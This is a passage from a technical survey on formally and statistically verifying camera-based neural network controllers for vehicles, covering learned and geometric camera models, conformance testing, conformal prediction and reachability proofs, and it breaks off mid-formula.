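The main alternative to contracts and confusion matrices, which describe only the network's estimates, is to model the images themselves. Engineers train a generator, a neural network that turns the vehicle's state and a few extra numbers into an image, and use it in place of the missing camera function. Every part of the loop is then a known formula that a verifier can analyse.

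Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, illustrate the benefit of a learned camera model with a car that brakes for an obstacle. The images that a particular generator can produce for a car 5 m ahead form a precisely defined set, unlike the real images of such a car.

Write G(x, w) for the generated image, where x is the state and w stands for the extra numbers, or hidden variables, which range over a set W. Joining the generator to the perception network h gives h(G(x, w)), a network with a handful of inputs instead of thousands of pixels. A proof about this joined network carries over to the real vehicle if

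for all x and all e in E, there is a w in W with s(x, e) = G(x, w).

In words, the generator must be able to produce every image that the real camera s can take in the same state.

### A generator for the runway

Katz and colleagues introduced this approach in 2021 for the taxiing aircraft. They took 10,000 pictures along 200 m of runway in the flight simulator X-Plane and reduced each to 8 × 16 grey pixels. They used these to train a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator makes pictures and a second network learns to distinguish them from the originals. The generator's inputs were the cross-track position, the heading and two hidden variables, meant to capture differences such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. Verification tools could not handle this generator, so Katz and colleagues trained a smaller network to imitate it.

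They then applied the cell method from the first section, with 128 × 128 cells. A verification tool bounded the steering angle in each cell over all values of the hidden variables, and every cell that overlapped the resulting box of next states counted as reachable.

The first property was that the plane stays on the runway, within 10 m of the centre line. Katz and colleagues proved it for every starting position on the runway, as long as the heading error was fairly small. The result was inconclusive for cells where the plane starts near the edge and points outwards. The second property was that the controller guides the plane towards the centre. For starts within 10 m of the centre line and with a heading error within 10°, the set of reachable cells shrank to a small region around the centre line and stopped changing after 16 seconds. That region is an invariant, and the method found it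 without anyone proposing it first.

The choice of W is a weak point. The two hidden variables ranged from −1 to 1 during training, but the first verification results showed that the generator often produced flawed pictures near the ends of that range, so Katz and colleagues cut it to between −0.8 and 0.8. This removes 36% of the combinations, and because the variables have no physical meaning, nobody can say which runway conditions were excluded.

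To check the generator, they searched for the generated image closest to each training image and measured the distance in pixel values. They did not expect exact matches, because for a given state the two hidden variables can cover only a two-dimensional surface in the 128-dimensional space of pixel values, and a real image with a little noise will almost always lie off that surface. The premise is therefore false if taken literally, and the important question is how much harm the gap does.

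### Rounding errors and the braking car

The bounds also overestimate what the joined network can do. Cai and colleagues trace this to steering bounds that ignore which state in the cell leads to which angle, and to rounding the reachable set up to whole cells after every step. They reduced both errors by analysing the generator, network and dynamics as a single function, over several steps at once. For the aircraft, the final region shrank from 661 cells to 240.

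Rounding is a bigger problem in their second example, a car that must stop before it hits a stationary vehicle. A grid of 10,000 cells covers distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s, and the car takes 20 pictures a second. A car that is 60 m away and moving at 0.3 m/s travels 1.5 cm per step. That may take it into the next cell, and the whole of that cell must then be counted as reachable. After about five seconds of such steps, the analysis must include the possibility that the car has crossed the whole 60 m. With rounding at every step, Cai and colleagues could not prove any cell safe. When they analysed three steps at a time, 38.7% of the cells were still undecided. Taking only five pictures a second cut this to 3.5%, although the car then braked slightly worse.

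### One image per state

Hidden variables add to the looseness, because the verifier has to allow for all their values at every step. Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, removed them by using a generator that produces exactly one 96 × 96-pixel grey image for each state. The revised version of the paper, *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, tests the generator on four small simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, driving up a hill, swinging a pendulum and braking. Its squared image error was 3 to 17 times lower than that of a GAN with two hidden variables, and the reachable sets were 2 to 637 times smaller.

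The training penalises differences between the generated and real images, both in their pixels and in the controller's actions on them. In the hill task, a model trained on pixels alone had a slightly lower image error (0.0023 against 0.0029), but its average action error was more than 13 times as large. Similar pixels are therefore poor evidence that the controller will behave the same way, which also makes the distance measure that Katz and colleagues used less convincing.

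When the verifier cannot decide a box of starting states, it has to split the box along one of the variables. Action-guided splitting chooses the variable by trying each in turn. It halves the box, simulates one run from the centre of each half and adds up how much the controller's actions differ between the runs. It then splits along the variable with the largest total. In the pole task, the cart's speed hardly affects whether the pole stays up, but it changes where the cart appears in later images. A rule based only on the pole's safety left 63% of the starting states undecided after 800 seconds on an ordinary processor, while action-guided splitting left 8%. In the braking task, action-guided splitting left 56% undecided, though the seven other methods did worse. On the two tasks with two variables, it left 1% and 4% after 400 seconds.

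These runs last only 20 steps, which is 0.4 seconds for the pole and 2 seconds for the car. A model with one image per state also cannot represent changes in lighting. Geng and colleagues proposed a statistical bound on the gap between modelled and real runs in the first version of their paper, but left this to future work in the revised version.

### Sun height as the hidden variable

In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues first finished the braking problem with the GAN that Cai and colleagues had released. They calculated forwards from the start and also backwards from the collision to find the states that can lead to it, then showed that the car never enters those states. The backward step settled 3,774 cells, more than any other part of their method.

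They then replaced the GAN with what they call a stochastic world model, whose hidden variables are physical quantities. The colour version of the braking problem has only one, the height of the sun, which ranges from 0° to 90°. The researchers recorded 240 drives in the simulator CARLA and trained the model on the frames from 150 of them. The model has fewer than 29,000 parameters and trains in about 30 seconds.

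| Camera model | Image | Verifier | Safe cells | Failing cells | Undecided cells | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | 32 × 32 grey | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| GAN | 32 × 32 grey | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| World model | 32 × 32 colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Most of the failing cells have little to do with perception, because no controller could stop in time from nearly a third of the grid. At full braking, about 7.9 m/s², a car travelling at 30 m/s needs 57 m to stop. Nearly all the undecided cells in the last row are ones the researchers had not yet analysed. They expect the full colour problem to take about 3,600 GPU-hours.

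The complete result in the middle row concerns a poor likeness of the camera. On a scale of structural similarity where 1 means identical, the grey GAN scored 0.449 against frames from the simulator. The colour world model scored 0.823, compared with 0.489 for a colour GAN with over 130 times as many parameters. (The comparison favours the world model, which received each frame's sun height while the GAN's hidden variables stayed at their middle values.)

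A safety result for the world model holds for every sun height in the range. The analysis lets the sun jump from the horizon to overhead between two frames, so the proof, like a perception contract, does not depend on how the light changes. But even with the right distance and sun height, the world model's images differ from the simulator's by about 30 of 256 brightness levels (root mean square). Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects the world model to the simulator.

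The researchers also replaced the benchmark's original perception network, whose attention layers are hard to bound, with a simpler convolutional network. In about ten GPU-hours, they verified 120 cells with the simpler network and 10 with an attention network of the original size. However, the attention network was more accurate, with an average distance error of 0.17 m compared with 0.38 m for the simpler network. At present, a team that wants a proof may have to accept a less accurate network.

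### Images derived from geometry

The camera function does not have to be learned if the scene is simple enough to describe mathematically. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, object that a learned generator may miss images that the real system would produce. They divide the picture into parts, such as a cart and its pole, and calculate how each part shifts or rotates with the state. This gives upper and lower limits for every pixel that provably hold for all states in a range. For colour images of 100 × 100 pixels, the calculation takes 4 to 26 seconds per time step. The method suits simulators, where the parts are known and nothing else appears in the picture.

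*Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) applies geometry to real, flat objects with known dimensions, such as runway markings or a road sign. Given the lens data and the corners of the shapes, the standard pinhole camera equations determine which pixels of a black-and-white image are white. In a comparison with real camera images of a sign at 640 × 480, the calculated corners were off by at most about 3 pixels.

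They use this model to bound the error of a network that estimates the camera's position and orientation, together called its pose:

error ≤ (δ + η)(L₁L₂ + 1) + L₂n + ε.

Here ε is the largest error on a grid of test poses with spacing η. L₁ limits how fast the image changes with the pose, and L₂ limits how fast the estimate changes with the image. Noise may flip up to n² pixels. δ is the greatest distance between two poses that produce the same image. On the worn road that looks the same from 0.4 m left and 0.4 m right of the centre, δ would be at least 0.8 m.

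A perception contract needs such a bound, which would cover untested poses. But the theorem has a gap, because a black-and-white pixel flips all at once, however small the movement, so no finite L₁ exists for an image that changes at all. The bound would need an extra allowance for these jumps. Santa Cruz and colleagues also estimate δ from sampled poses, and they exclude large obstructions and general changes in lighting, which would flip too many pixels.

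### Comparing the premises

A generator implies a contract. For each state, collect the estimates that the network produces from all the generated images:

M_G(x) = {h(G(x, w)) : w in W}.

If the generator can produce every real image, the real network conforms to M_G. The reverse is not true, because a real image may differ from every generated one and still lead to an estimate in M_G(x). The safety proof uses only the estimates, so it requires only that the real network conform to M_G.

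A generator is also harder to test than a contract. One picture taken from a surveyed position can show that a perception system violates its contract. To test a generator, an engineer has to find the generated image nearest to the real picture and decide how close is close enough, and the safety requirement doesn't set a threshold for pixel distance. It makes more sense to ignore the pixels and check whether the estimate from the real picture lies in M_G(x), which amounts to testing a contract. The action errors that Geng and colleagues report are a step in this direction, but they are averages, and a proof requires a worst-case bound.

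When the network changes, a contract derived from the controller and the physics stays valid, and the engineers only have to run their stored pictures through the new network. The world model of Akinwande and colleagues also stays usable. Its training frames came from drives under the original controller, but they fitted the model to the images alone and did not tune it to that controller. The engineers still have to repeat the verification, which takes hundreds of GPU-hours. The deterministic model would also need retraining. Geng and colleagues write that it "fits the given controller rather than the camera" when its training gives too much weight to the controller's actions.

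Generators are better than contracts at showing why a vehicle fails. A contract violation found by a solver is only a pair of numbers, such as a true offset of 1.2 m and an estimate of −0.5 m. A failure found with a generator comes with a picture, and if the hidden variable is the height of the sun, the engineer also learns which lighting conditions to investigate. The picture may be an artefact, like the flawed ones at the edge of Katz and colleagues' range, so someone should recreate the scene in a full simulator, where other researchers have found failures caused by weather and light. Conformance tests also produce pictures, and these are real, but they cover only the conditions that someone thought to record.

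A generator also lets a verifier cover the states between the test images. If a network fails in one ten-thousandth of a cell, a test with 300 random images from that cell would miss the failure 97% of the time, whereas a verifier has to account for every state in the cell. But the verifier can find the failure only if the generator reproduces whatever in the image causes it. If the cause is a tar seam that appeared in none of the training images, the proof will miss the failure too.

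## What a finite set of test images says about an error bound

Without a trustworthy camera model, engineers have to check conformance by sampling. Conformance requires the estimate h(s(x, e)) to lie in M(x) for every state x in the invariant and every e in the chosen range of environments, but a test covers only N pictures. The testers draw N pairs of a state and environment parameters from some distribution D, record a picture for each pair and count the misses, meaning the estimates that lie outside M(x). At best, such a count supports the claim

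P[h(s(x, e)) ∈ M(x)] ≥ 1 − ε, for x and e drawn from D,

where ε is a small miss rate. "Always" has become "nearly always", and only for pictures drawn in the same way as the test pictures.

Even this weaker claim may be false, because the N pictures may by chance contain unusually few misses. A second probability, δ, limits this risk. If the testers repeated the whole test many times with fresh pictures, their claim would be wrong in at most a fraction δ of the repetitions. The confidence is 1 − δ. Taking more pictures reduces the risk of a wrong claim or allows a claim closer to the true miss rate, but it doesn't change how often the network misses.

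### From the observed rate to the true rate

Hsieh and colleagues derive their margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to the average of N independent values between 0 and 1. The average exceeds its expected value by t or more with probability at most exp(−2Nt²). Count each conforming image as 1 and each miss as 0. The average is then the observed conformance rate p̂, and its expected value is the true rate p. Setting exp(−2Nt²) equal to δ and solving for t gives, with confidence 1 − δ,

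p ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / 2N).

For 300 images and 90% confidence, the square root is 0.062. If 285 of the 300 images conform, the observed rate is 95% and the true rate is at least 88.8%.

Hoeffding's inequality gives the same margin for every observed rate because it also has to hold for a network that misses half the time, where counts vary most. Counts vary much less when the true rate of conforming images is near 100%, and an exact calculation then gives a tighter bound. If the true miss rate is ε, the chance that N independent images contain no miss is (1 − ε)ᴺ. For 300 images, this is 10% when ε = 0.76%. So if all 300 images conform, the miss rate is at most 0.76% with 90% confidence, whereas Hoeffding's inequality gives only 6.2%. With 15 misses in 300 images, the exact calculation gives a true conformance rate of about 93% or higher at the same confidence.

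These figures hold for a single cell chosen in advance. The finest lane-keeping grid has 160 cells, and if each claim has a 10% chance of being wrong, as many as 16 may be wrong on average. By the union bound, the probability that at least one claim is wrong is at most the sum of their individual probabilities of being wrong. To keep the total at 10%, each cell's claim can have at most a 0.1/160, or 0.0625%, chance of being wrong. The bound on the miss rate then rises from 0.76% to 2.4%, even if all 48,000 images conform. LaneNet did much worse, since only several cells had observed conformance rates above 90%.

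As Hsieh and colleagues warn, none of these rates is a probability that the car is safe, because nobody knows how their uniform sampling relates to what a car encounters on the road.

### Two hundred steps in a row

A 20-second drive has 200 steps. Suppose every image conformed in every cell the car visits, and take 0.76% as the chance of a miss at each step. By the union bound, the chance of at least one miss during the drive is at most 200 × 0.76%, or about 153%. This bound is useless because no probability exceeds 100%. If misses at different steps were independent, the chance of a drive with no misses would be 0.9924²⁰⁰, or about 21.5%.

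The union bound becomes useful only with far more images. The table gives the number of images each cell needs, with no misses, for 90% confidence.

| Accepted risk of a miss in 200 steps | Miss rate allowed per step | Faultless images per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05% | 4,600 |
| 1% | 0.005% | 46,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.0005% | 460,000 |

For 90% confidence in all 160 cells at once, the requirement in the last row rises to about 1.5 million images per cell, or 236 million in total. With Hoeffding's inequality instead of the exact calculation, a single cell alone would need about 46 billion images.

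All these figures depend on the car's position within a cell varying as it did in the test. Suppose the network fails only in a narrow strip that makes up 0.5% of a cell. A car that drives along the strip gets a wrong estimate at every step, even though the cell's miss rate is well below 0.76%. If the car visits no part of the cell more than twice as often as the test sampled it, the miss rate can at most double.

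However, a miss does not always cause a crash. Suppose the one-variable car is at the left-hand edge of its invariant, 1.2 m from the centre line, and the network underestimates the offset by 3 m. The contract allows an error of at most 1.2 m there, so this is a miss. The car moves to 1.56 m, which is outside the invariant but still in its lane, which extends to 2 m. If the following estimates are correct, the car is at 1.25 m after one step and back inside the invariant after two. Three such misses in a row would take it out of the lane, to 2.08 m. Hsieh and colleagues also expect closed loops to tolerate occasional misclassifications, and they cite an experiment in which one did. The chance of a drive without misses is therefore a lower bound on the chance of a safe drive.

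### Errors that never appeared in the test

If an error never occurs in N independent images, its true rate is at most about 3/N with 95% confidence (the exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/N)). Several errors never occurred in the taxiing study. Păsăreanu and colleagues had 2,101 images in which the aircraft pointed left, and TaxiNet never classified it as pointing right. They gave this error probability 0 in their model, but the 95% upper bound on its rate is 0.14%. They had only 398 images in which the aircraft was far to the left of the line. TaxiNet never placed it to the right of the line in these images, so the bound for that error is 0.75%.

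The zero for the heading concerns a dangerous error. If the aircraft points left and the network estimates that it is on the centre line and pointing right, the controller turns it further left, past the 35° limit. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that TaxiNet makes no such "blatant" errors in their data and that a formal proof could rule them out.

They left unobserved errors out of their confidence intervals because, in one analysis, including them increased the computing time from 6 seconds to 141 and hardly changed the intervals. The change was small because nearly all failures by over-turning within two control steps come from two right turns in a row. At the published frequencies, giving the heading error a probability of 0.14% instead of 0 raises the probability of such a failure only from 0.0098 to 0.0099. The probability of failing through two left turns rises about twentyfold, but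 from a very low level.

### When misses come together

Suppose 1% of drives are foggy, and the network is wrong in every frame of a foggy drive and right in all other frames. The miss rate per frame is then 1%. An engineer who knows only this rate might assume that misses are independent. The table gives the resulting chance of failure in a 200-step drive.

| The vehicle fails after | If misses were independent | With the fog |
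|---|---|---|
| One miss | 86.6% | 1% |
| Three misses in a row | 0.02% | 1% |

Assuming that misses are independent overstates the risk 87-fold if one miss is enough to cause a failure, but understates it about 50-fold if a failure takes three misses in a row, as it does for the car at the edge of its invariant.

The union bound holds however the misses are distributed, and it is sometimes exact. Suppose the car passes one shiny drain cover on every 20-second drive, and the reflection causes a miss in one of the drive's 200 frames. The miss rate is 0.5% per frame, and the union bound for the whole drive is 100%, which is exact because every drive contains a miss. Assuming independence would give 63%.

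Fog also makes the test unreliable if the images come from too few drives. Among 300 frames from 300 separate drives, at least one is foggy about 95% of the time. But if all 300 frames come from one drive, they give little more information about fog than a single frame would, and there is a 99% chance that none is foggy. If none is foggy, the testers would claim 90% confidence that the miss rate is at most 0.76%, when it is actually 1%.

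Hsieh and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing each image independently from three types of road and two kinds of light. But in their model of the car, the environment parameters stay fixed throughout a drive. Suppose that in one cell LaneNet always fails on six-lane roads at dawn and never fails under the other five combinations of road and light. The cell's conformance rate is then 83%, but a car on a six-lane road at dawn gets a wrong estimate every time it is in that cell. The 300 images include only about 50 for each combination. Even if all 50 conform, the miss rate for that combination could be as high as 4.5%, at 90% confidence.

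TaxiNet's run-time guard rejects 17.9% of images, and the modelled aircraft aborts after ten rejections in a row. The chance of ten rejections in a row depends on whether the results are independent. If they are, the chance is 0.179¹⁰, or about 1 in 30 million. If poor light makes the guard reject one image and lasts through the next nine, the chance is closer to 17.9%.

### Conformal prediction

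So far, the bound has been fixed and the testers have estimated how often the network breaks it. Conformal prediction starts from an acceptable miss rate and finds a bound to match. Engineers take K labelled images that played no part in training the network, called the calibration set. They calculate the perception error for each image, such as the distance in metres between the estimated and true offsets, and sort the errors from smallest to largest. The bound is the error at position

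⌈(K + 1)(1 − ε)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 300 images and an acceptable miss rate of 5%, this is the 286th smallest error. A new error drawn in the same way is no larger than this bound with a probability of at least 95%. That probability is the coverage.

*Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives a short proof. If all orderings of the 300 old errors and the new one are equally likely, the new error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 301st. The probability that it is among the 286 smallest is therefore 286/301, or just over 95%.

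Statisticians call the assumption about orderings exchangeability. Independent draws from a single distribution satisfy it, but it fails when the test frames come from one drive in clear weather and the new frame comes from tomorrow's drive. Tomorrow may be foggy, and then the error on the new frame is likely to be the largest.

If the position in the formula exceeds K, the method gives an infinite bound. To avoid this, K must be at least (1 − ε)/ε. That is 19 images for a miss rate of 5%, 999 for 0.1%, and 199,999 for 0.0005%, the rate required for a risk of 0.1% over 200 steps.

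The guarantee holds even if the network fits the data extremely poorly, but the bound is then large (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*). The network that always outputs 0 m is an example. If the car's offset is uniformly distributed between −1.2 m and 1.2 m, conformal prediction gives this network an error bound of about 1.14 m at 95% coverage. The bound is valid, but an engineer can learn hardly anything from it about the car's position.

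### Average coverage and coverage in each state

Coverage of 95% is an average over everything that varies between the images, including the car's position and the light. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) illustrates this with two groups making up 90% and 10% of a population. If the prediction is always within the bound for the large group and never for the small one, the predictions still achieve the promised 90% coverage.

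In the lane-keeping study, eight of the 160 cells contain 5% of the sampled states, so a bound with 95% coverage could fail on every image from those eight cells. Those cells might well cover the dangerous states where LaneNet performs worst. Conformance has to hold in each state, so an average over all states is a poor substitute for it.

Lindemann and colleagues note that no method can guarantee 95% coverage in every individual state without further assumptions. When states vary continuously, a finite test practically never includes the same state twice, so it provides almost no information about any single state. Engineers can calibrate separately for groups of states. The lane-keeping study has enough images for 960 bounds, one for each combination of cell, road type and light, each based on about 50 images. Coverage would still be an average within each group, so the narrow strip where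 the network always fails could go unnoticed.

### The luck of one calibration set

Coverage is also an average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have drawn, although they normally have only one. If its errors happen to be small, the bound is too tight and the actual coverage is lower than planned. For independent errors with a continuous distribution, statisticians know exactly how the actual coverage varies. It follows a beta distribution, a standard family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1:

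Beta(K + 1 − l, l), where l = (K + 1)ε rounded down.

With 300 images and a target of 95%, actual coverage usually lies between about 92% and 97%. This range narrows with the square root of the number of images, as *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes for object detection in camera images, so halving it takes four times as many images. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) gives an example with 1,000 calibration points and a target of about 96%, where coverage falls between 95% and 97% in roughly nine cases out of ten.

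Averaging over many calibrations hides this spread. Lindemann and colleagues simulated a robot with noisy sensors and repeated the calibration 500 times, checking one new case each time. With 100, 500 and 1,000 calibration samples, the bound held in 96.3%, 94.7% and 95.7% of the repetitions. All three rates are close to the 95% target, even though a single calibration with 100 samples is much less reliable than one with 1,000.

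This also explains why conformal prediction seems to need fewer images than the earlier calculation. For a miss rate of 0.0005%, conformal prediction needs 199,999 images, while the earlier calculation needs 460,000 without a miss for 90% confidence. But with 199,999 images, the actual miss rate exceeds 0.0005% in about 37% of calibrations. The average over all calibrations is still 0.0005% because the rate is lower in the others.

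To control both probabilities, engineers can choose a larger error from the sorted list. Lindemann and colleagues describe a correction based on Hoeffding's inequality, which replaces 1 − ε in the formula with

1 − ε + √(ln(1/δ) / 2K).

For 300 images and 90% confidence, the added term is again 0.062. This raises a 95% target to 101.2%, so this method gives no finite bound. The exact beta distribution requires a much smaller correction. Using the 291st smallest error instead of the 286th gives at least 95% coverage with 90% confidence.

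The beta distribution applies only if the errors are independent and new errors come from the same distribution. According to *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026), actual coverage may not follow it when the data depend on one another or the distribution shifts.

### Treating a whole drive as one sample

Successive frames of a drive are not exchangeable, so a bound calibrated on single frames does not guarantee anything about the whole drive. A union bound can cover the whole drive, but it requires a very low miss rate at each step. For a 5% risk over 200 steps, that rate can be at most 0.025%, and a separate finite bound for each step would take at least 3,999 calibration drives.

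In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) consider such bounds too conservative for long drives. They score each drive by its largest error, so a foggy drive counts as one bad sample whether the fog spoils one frame or all 200. Conformal prediction works on these scores because separate drives can be exchangeable even if the errors within each drive are strongly correlated. It can give a bound that holds throughout a new drive with a probability of at least 95%, and 19 drives are enough to make that bound finite.

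Scoring whole drives also reduces the amount of data needed to show that a risk is very low. If 2,302 independent drives contain no miss, then with 90% confidence at most 0.1% of such drives contain one. At 200 frames each, these drives contain about 460,000 images, or about 13 hours of driving. The earlier calculation required that many images for every cell.

In return, the guarantee is narrower. It covers only drives of the same length that start in similar states and conditions, and it gives no assurance about states that the car rarely visits. The controller must also stay the same, because it determines where the car goes and so which errors occur. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) leaves drives recorded with a different controller to future work. A test that samples each cell directly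 does not depend on the controller.

A single bound for the whole drive has to be large enough for the places where the network performs worst. Waite and colleagues therefore divide the states into M regions and record each drive's largest error in each region. If each region's bound fails with probability at most ε/M, then by the union bound, the probability that any of them fails is at most ε. The later paper by Geng and colleagues also allows unequal shares of this risk across regions.

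They tested this on a simulated car that drives up a hill and estimates its position from blurred images. Of 4,000 drives, they used 500 to choose the regions, 1,500 to calibrate the bounds and 2,000 to test them. An algorithm that searches for regions with small errors will find some where the errors are small only by luck, so calibrating the bounds on the same 500 drives would make them too tight.

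With two to seven regions, the bounds held throughout 94.7% to 96.1% of the test drives, against a target of 95%. The lowest figures are consistent with the guarantee, since chance can shift the result by about 1.5 percentage points with this many drives. The union bound can push coverage well above the target when misses in different regions occur on the same drive. Coverage stayed close to 95%, which suggests that such overlaps were rare.

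Adding regions increases the data needed. With a total risk of 5% split equally, seven regions need at least 139 calibration drives to get finite bounds, and 160 cells would need at least 3,199.

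## Using estimated error bounds in closed-loop proofs

An error bound that holds throughout 95% of drives describes the perception network. To draw conclusions about the vehicle, engineers have to work out how errors within that bound affect its motion through the controller and the dynamics. They usually prove that the vehicle is safe assuming the bound always holds, and then allow for the 5% risk that it fails during a drive.

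### From errors to positions

Let v_k be the perception error at step k of a drive, x_k the true state at that step and H(x) the error bound in state x. As a contract, M(x) contains every estimate within H(x) of the true value. Geng and colleagues calibrate H on whole drives of T steps, so that

P[|v_k| ≤ H(x_k) at every step up to T] ≥ 1 − ε.

A verification tool then computes a set R_k for each step, containing every state the vehicle could be in if no error exceeded H. Their theorem is that

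P[x_k ∈ R_k at every step up to T] ≥ 1 − ε.

The vehicle can leave these sets only if some error exceeds H. H combines the regional bounds from the previous section, whose risks of failure add up to ε, so this happens on at most a fraction ε of drives. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the vehicle is therefore safe with probability at least 1 − ε.

With ε = 5%, the proof supports the claim that a new drive of T steps is safe with at least 95% probability if it uses the same controller and conditions as the calibration drives and its starting state comes from the same distribution.

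The 95% claim covers only one drive. Over ten drives, the chance that at least one breaks its bounds may be as high as 50%. The 95% is also an average over starting states, so a rare starting state could lead to failure every time. Random variation in the calibration set matters less here than with 300 images. With 1,500 calibration drives and a single region, using the 1,437th smallest error instead of the 1,426th makes the 95% hold with 90% confidence.

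### Letting the bound vary with the state

The one-variable car shows why regions help. It tolerates an underestimate of 1.2 m at the edge of its invariant and 3.6 m when it is 0.6 m from the centre line. Suppose the network's errors reach 1.5 m within 0.6 m of the line but only 0.5 m further out. The proof fails with a single bound of 1.5 m because that is too large at the edge. Separate bounds of 1.5 m and 0.5 m for the two regions are both small enough. A bound that varies only with time does not help if different drives reach the edge at different times.

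Waite and colleagues introduced this method in February 2025, and Geng and colleagues extended it in December. Both teams choose the regions by minimising a weighted sum of the regional bounds. In the later version the sum is

L = Σ γᵗ nᵢ ηᵢ,

taken over all recorded states, where ηᵢ is the bound of the region that contains the state, nᵢ is the number of recorded states in that region and t is the time step. With γ = 0.9, early steps count more, because an overestimate at the start of a drive grows at every later step. The sum is a stand-in for the size of the reachable sets, which would take far too long to compute for every candidate.

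A genetic algorithm searches for the best partition. It starts with 1,000 random ways of cutting the state space into boxes. In each of 100 rounds, it keeps the better half and replaces the rest by combining and randomly altering the ones it kept.

In the simulated hill-climbing task, the car's position can range over 1.8 units. With a single error bound for all states, Waite and colleagues obtained a reachable set 0.939 units wide at its widest, more than half the track. Using seven regions of equal width, each with its own bound, reduced this to 0.203 units, and using seven optimised regions reduced it to 0.115. The controller received the car's true speed in these tests, so only the position estimate was uncertain.

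Bounds that vary only with time gave 0.225 in the first study. Geng and colleagues tuned that method more carefully and got 0.177. The table compares the tuned version with regional bounds that share the risk equally.

| Bounds | Widest reachable set | Sum of widths over 90 steps | Verification time (hours) | Test drives within the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varying with time | 0.177 | 5.508 | 48 | 94.2% |
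| Two regions | 0.456 | 9.845 | 116 | 95.1% |
| Three regions | 0.203 | 6.072 | 100 | 95.3% |
| Four regions | 0.168 | 5.266 | 107 | 95.4% |
| Seven regions | 0.115 | 4.360 | 256 | 95.2% |

Regional bounds do better here only with at least four regions. With seven, the widest set is about a third narrower, but verification takes five times as long. When a reachable set overlaps two regions, the tool has to follow each case separately, and these branches multiply. Letting the algorithm divide the risk unequally among the regions made little difference.

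The gain nearly disappears in the second case study, in which a one-tenth-scale racing car uses a laser scanner to round a corner. Over 50 steps, or five seconds, the reachable sets cover 2.456 m² with separate bounds for nine regions and 2.469 m² with the best time-based bounds. The verified distance from the wall improves by about a centimetre, to 21 cm. One likely reason is that all the cars start in a small area with the same throttle setting and reach the corner at about the same time, which makes time almost as informative as position. The regional bounds also held on 97.5% of test drives, more than the required 95%, so they were somewhat wider than necessary.

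This car's controller always steers fully left or fully right, which creates many more branches. Geng and colleagues therefore merge similar branches into one larger set. Allowing at most 100 branches instead of 300 halved the verification time to 109 hours without reducing the verified distance from the wall. With only 25 branches, the time fell to 49 hours, but the verified distance shrank to 9 cm.

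### Intervals around detection rates

The Markov chains described earlier use observed frequencies as if they were exact. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) replaces each frequency with an interval. Its example is a car that brakes when the image network YOLO11 detects an obstacle ahead.

They first divide the distance to the obstacle into bins and compute a confidence interval for the detection rate in each bin. For an overall confidence of 95% with ten bins, each interval needs 99.5% confidence, by the union bound. An interval for the average rate in a bin may still miss the rate at one end of the bin, so they fit a smooth curve to the detection rate over all distances and extend each interval in both directions by the amount the curve changes within the bin.

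Both steps affect the best bin size, because wide bins require a lot of widening and narrow bins contain too few pictures. In one of their tests, the true detection rate falls from 56% at 32.5 m to 44% at 37.5 m. Suppose there are 860 pictures per metre, about as many as they recorded in the driving simulator CARLA, and the bins cover 50 m. At 35 m, the final interval then extends about 15 percentage points either side of the observed rate with 5 m bins, 8 points with 1 m bins and 15 points with 20 cm bins.

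The probabilistic model checker PRISM then calculates the lowest and highest probability of a safe stop for any detection rates within the intervals. The result has two separate probabilities, as in "with 95% confidence, the car stops safely on at least 99% of approaches." The 95% accounts for chance in which pictures were sampled, while the 99% is the minimum share of approaches that end in a safe stop. More pictures can narrow the calculated range but cannot make the car safer. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 94%, a lower bound on the chance that a new approach ends safely, averaged over both the data and the approach. Conformal prediction gives only a single, combined figure of this kind.

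To test the method, Cleaveland and colleagues ran the braking car 500 times in CARLA from 50 m away at 20 m/s. It crashed 330 times, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 62% to 70% for the true crash probability. Their calculated range contained this interval for every bin size. When they left out the widening step, the range contained the interval only for small bins, and it never did when they used plain frequencies.

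The guarantee assumes that the true detection rate changes within a bin no more than the fitted curve does. A detector that suddenly fails at one distance would violate this assumption. Cleaveland and colleagues report that the assumption largely held in their tests and leave theoretical analysis of it to future work.

The confidence intervals also treat the pictures as independent, although about 181,000 pictures came from only 500 recorded approaches. A 5 m bin has about 4,300 pictures, and at a detection rate of 50% the interval before widening is about ±2 points. If all the pictures from each approach gave the same result, the correct interval would be about ±6 points.

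### Finding the worst errors within a bound

Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, take the error bound as given and look for the most damaging sequence of errors within it. For the taxiing aircraft, the safety margin is l(x) = 10 − |p|, where p is the cross-track error in metres. Hamilton-Jacobi analysis, a method from control theory, computes

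V(x, t) = the smallest value of l between time t and the end of the run,

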